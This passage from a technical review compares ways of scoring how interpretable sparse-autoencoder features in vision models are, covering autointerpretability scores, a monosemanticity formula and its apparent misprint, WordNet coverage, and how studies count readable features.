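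3. Find the ten pictures that activate a feature most. For five of them, show a language model the captions and the feature's activation in each square, from 0 to 10, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions of ten new pictures, of which five are the remaining top pictures and five are random. Ask it to predict the activation in all 160 squares.
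5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The result is the autointerpretability score, which is 1 when the predictions have a perfect linear relation to the true activations and about 0 when they are random guesses. If the true activations in four squares are 8, 6, 1 and 0 and the predictions are 9, 5, 0 and 2, the score is 0.93. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because it measures only how closely the two patterns match.

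A name can score high and still be incomplete. In one published example, the language model described a feature as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions scored 0.76. The explanation doesn't mention sky, although the model's input included a square captioned as cloudy blue sky with an activation of 6, the same as a square with a green leaf.

Chiaburu and colleagues used three collections: photographs of birds (CUB), 100 classes of ImageNet, and the assorted objects of Caltech 101. The encoders were DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. For each combination they trained three dictionaries of 12,288 features, using ReLU, TopK and matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time. They scored 200 of the most active features in each. These are the mean scores, averaged over the three collections:

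| Dictionary | Share of features active on a patch | DINOv2 | Vision transformer | SigLIP | Features with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 60–81% |
| TopK | 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 36–57% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 55–80% |

The ReLU and TopK dictionaries are hardly sparse. TopK keeps about 2,460 features active on every patch, while the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues keeps an average of eight. The low TopK scores are therefore weak evidence of how TopK dictionaries perform at the sparsity other researchers use. Matching pursuit, with 100 active features, is closer to normal practice.

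The last column is also a generous measure of readability. With 160 squares, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough for significance, though it explains less than 3% of the variation. Negative correlations also seem to count. For TopK on the standard vision transformer and ImageNet, 57% of the features passed, although the median correlation was 0.05. At most half of the features can have a correlation above the median, so some must have passed with negative correlations, meaning that their predictions were systematically wrong.

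The captions carry real information. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them in one setting, the mean score dropped from 0.35 to −0.01. But the score also depends on the language model, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 across six versions of Gemma. A low score can mean that the feature is obscure, that the captions left something out or that the language model's reasoning was poor.

A small survey compared the procedure with people. Sixteen participants with usable answers explained two features, one for branches and one for water, then predicted their activations on ten pictures each. People averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. On the 14 pictures where the feature was active somewhere, human and model scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging, but both features are concrete and easy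 to see, so the survey doesn't test whether the score would match human judgement for a feature such as "the 1950s".

### The monosemanticity score

Other measures need no names at all. Label entropy is one, but it requires class labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduces another that requires only a second image encoder to judge how similar two pictures are. The monosemanticity score of feature $k$ is the average similarity of all pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

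$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m}$$

Here $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the second encoder's embeddings of pictures $n$ and $m$, and $\tilde a_n$ is the feature's activation on picture $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose three pictures have activations of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the first two have a similarity of 0.8. Only that pair has nonzero weight, so the score is 0.8.

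The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which would give 0.13 in this example. The published results can't come from that formula, because it would give a koala feature active on 1% of the pictures a score of at most 0.0001, and the paper reports scores of around 0.9 for such features.

Pach and colleagues tested the score with 71 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each question showed the 16 pictures that most strongly activated each of two features or neurons and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each of 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 56%, close to chance. For the largest differences, it was 93.5% according to the main text but 100% according to the appendix.

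People judged only the pictures that activated a feature most strongly, but the score covers all pictures, so the study doesn't test how well the score works for weak activations. Participants also didn't have to say what the pictures had in common.

The score also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. For one dictionary of CLIP's output, the average score was 0.19 with DINOv2 and 0.61 with a smaller CLIP, while CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 and 0.48. Dictionary features scored higher with both encoders, but a score such as 0.6 can't be interpreted without knowing which encoder was used. The choice of encoder could also change which features score best. DINOv2 would probably rate a French football shirt and a French fighter jet as dissimilar, and so give Fry's France feature a low score, even though people can easily name it.

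Sparser dictionaries tend to score higher. With one feature active per picture, the average score was 0.37, but the dictionary recovered 31% of the variance. With 50 active, the average score fell to 0.07 and the recovered variance rose to 75%. A dictionary's score can therefore rise because it captures less of each picture.

### Do the measures agree?

Chiaburu and colleagues compared their own score with the monosemanticity score and five common measures across all 27 dictionaries. They conclude that the established measures correlate neither with one another nor with autointerpretability. There are three exceptions, all among these measures:

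- the share of features that are active
- coherence, the highest similarity between any two directions
- the distance between each direction and the nearest real token

These three correlate strongly with one another. However, the sparser dictionaries had higher coherence, even though under the linear representation hypothesis we would expect sparse features to have nearly perpendicular directions.

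This is a useful warning against relying on a single score, but some of the disagreement probably comes from how the scores were calculated. Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed formula for monosemanticity, which divides by the number of pairs and so gives higher scores to features that are active on many pictures. In all nine combinations of encoder and collection, ReLU dictionaries scored highest and matching pursuit lowest, the same order as their shares of active features. Chiaburu and colleagues contrast their scores, which range from 0.0004 to 0.106, with values of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the original paper, but the two sets aren't on the same scale.

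The same problem affects a test on bird photographs. The raw numbers in DINOv2's final tokens scored higher than the dictionary's features on monosemanticity (0.060 against 0.050) but lower on autointerpretability (0.28 against 0.35). Raw numbers are rarely zero, so the printed monosemanticity formula favours them. Recalculating with the total weight in the denominator would show whether the two rankings really differ.

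The ReLU dictionaries for DINOv2 have a coherence of 0.3146 on all three collections, and all six for the other two encoders have 0.2111. Separately trained dictionaries should not agree to four decimal places, and both values are close to what random directions would give, so training may have barely moved these directions from where they started. If so, the ReLU dictionaries combine many active features with low coherence for a reason unrelated to the linear representation hypothesis, and they could produce much of the unexpected correlation. Nearly random directions would also be enough to reach a mean autointerpretability score of 0.32.

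### Matching features to WordNet

Coverage is the share of a WordNet group's classes that activate a feature, and it requires no language model or similarity judgements. It doesn't measure how broad the group is, so Olson and colleagues added height, the average number of steps up the WordNet tree from the feature's classes to the smallest group that contains them all. A feature for a single class has a height of 0, and one for two species listed directly under "whale" has a height of 1.

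Lowering the required coverage from 0.99 to 0.75 raises the number of features that pass across all 40 layers of DINOv2 only from 479 to 593, out of 491,520. None of the model's 61,440 original neurons passed even at the lower threshold. As with the tree of life that Pach and colleagues used, the test can detect only features for categories already in the tree, so a perfect feature for yellow things, blur or Christmas would fail.

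### How many features are readable?

The published shares range from a tenth of a percent to about four fifths:

| Study | What counts as a success | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | The best of three descriptions reaches 0.2 for overlap and 0.3 for activation on generated pictures | About 5,000 of 7,690, or 65% |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | Predicted and true activations have a significant correlation | 36–81%, depending on the dictionary |
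| Olson and colleagues | The feature is active on every class in a WordNet group | 0.1% over all layers, 0.7% at layer 36 |

These studies use very different standards. Ferrando and colleagues accept any description that scores well enough, and their overlap threshold of 0.2 is close to the average score. Olson and colleagues accept only complete groups of ImageNet classes. The 0.1% therefore doesn't show that the other 99.9% of DINOv2's features are meaningless, and a feature among the 65% may still have a vague or incomplete description.

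The studies also count different features. Ferrando and colleagues leave out features that are never active, while Olson and colleagues include every feature in the dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues score 200 of 12,288 features (under 2%), chosen for their high average activation. Lim and colleagues found that frequent, strong features were easier to interpret than rare, weak ones, so the share of interpretable features in a whole dictionary would probably be lower. The 79% from Pach and colleagues doesn't belong in the table because it measures how often people agreed with a score, not how many features they could understand.

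To compare the dictionaries, we would need to apply the same test to a random sample of active features from each one and to the same number of random directions. Ferrando and colleagues come closest, because they report results for random directions. But they give only averages for these, so we can't tell how many random directions would have passed the thresholds that 65% of the features passed.
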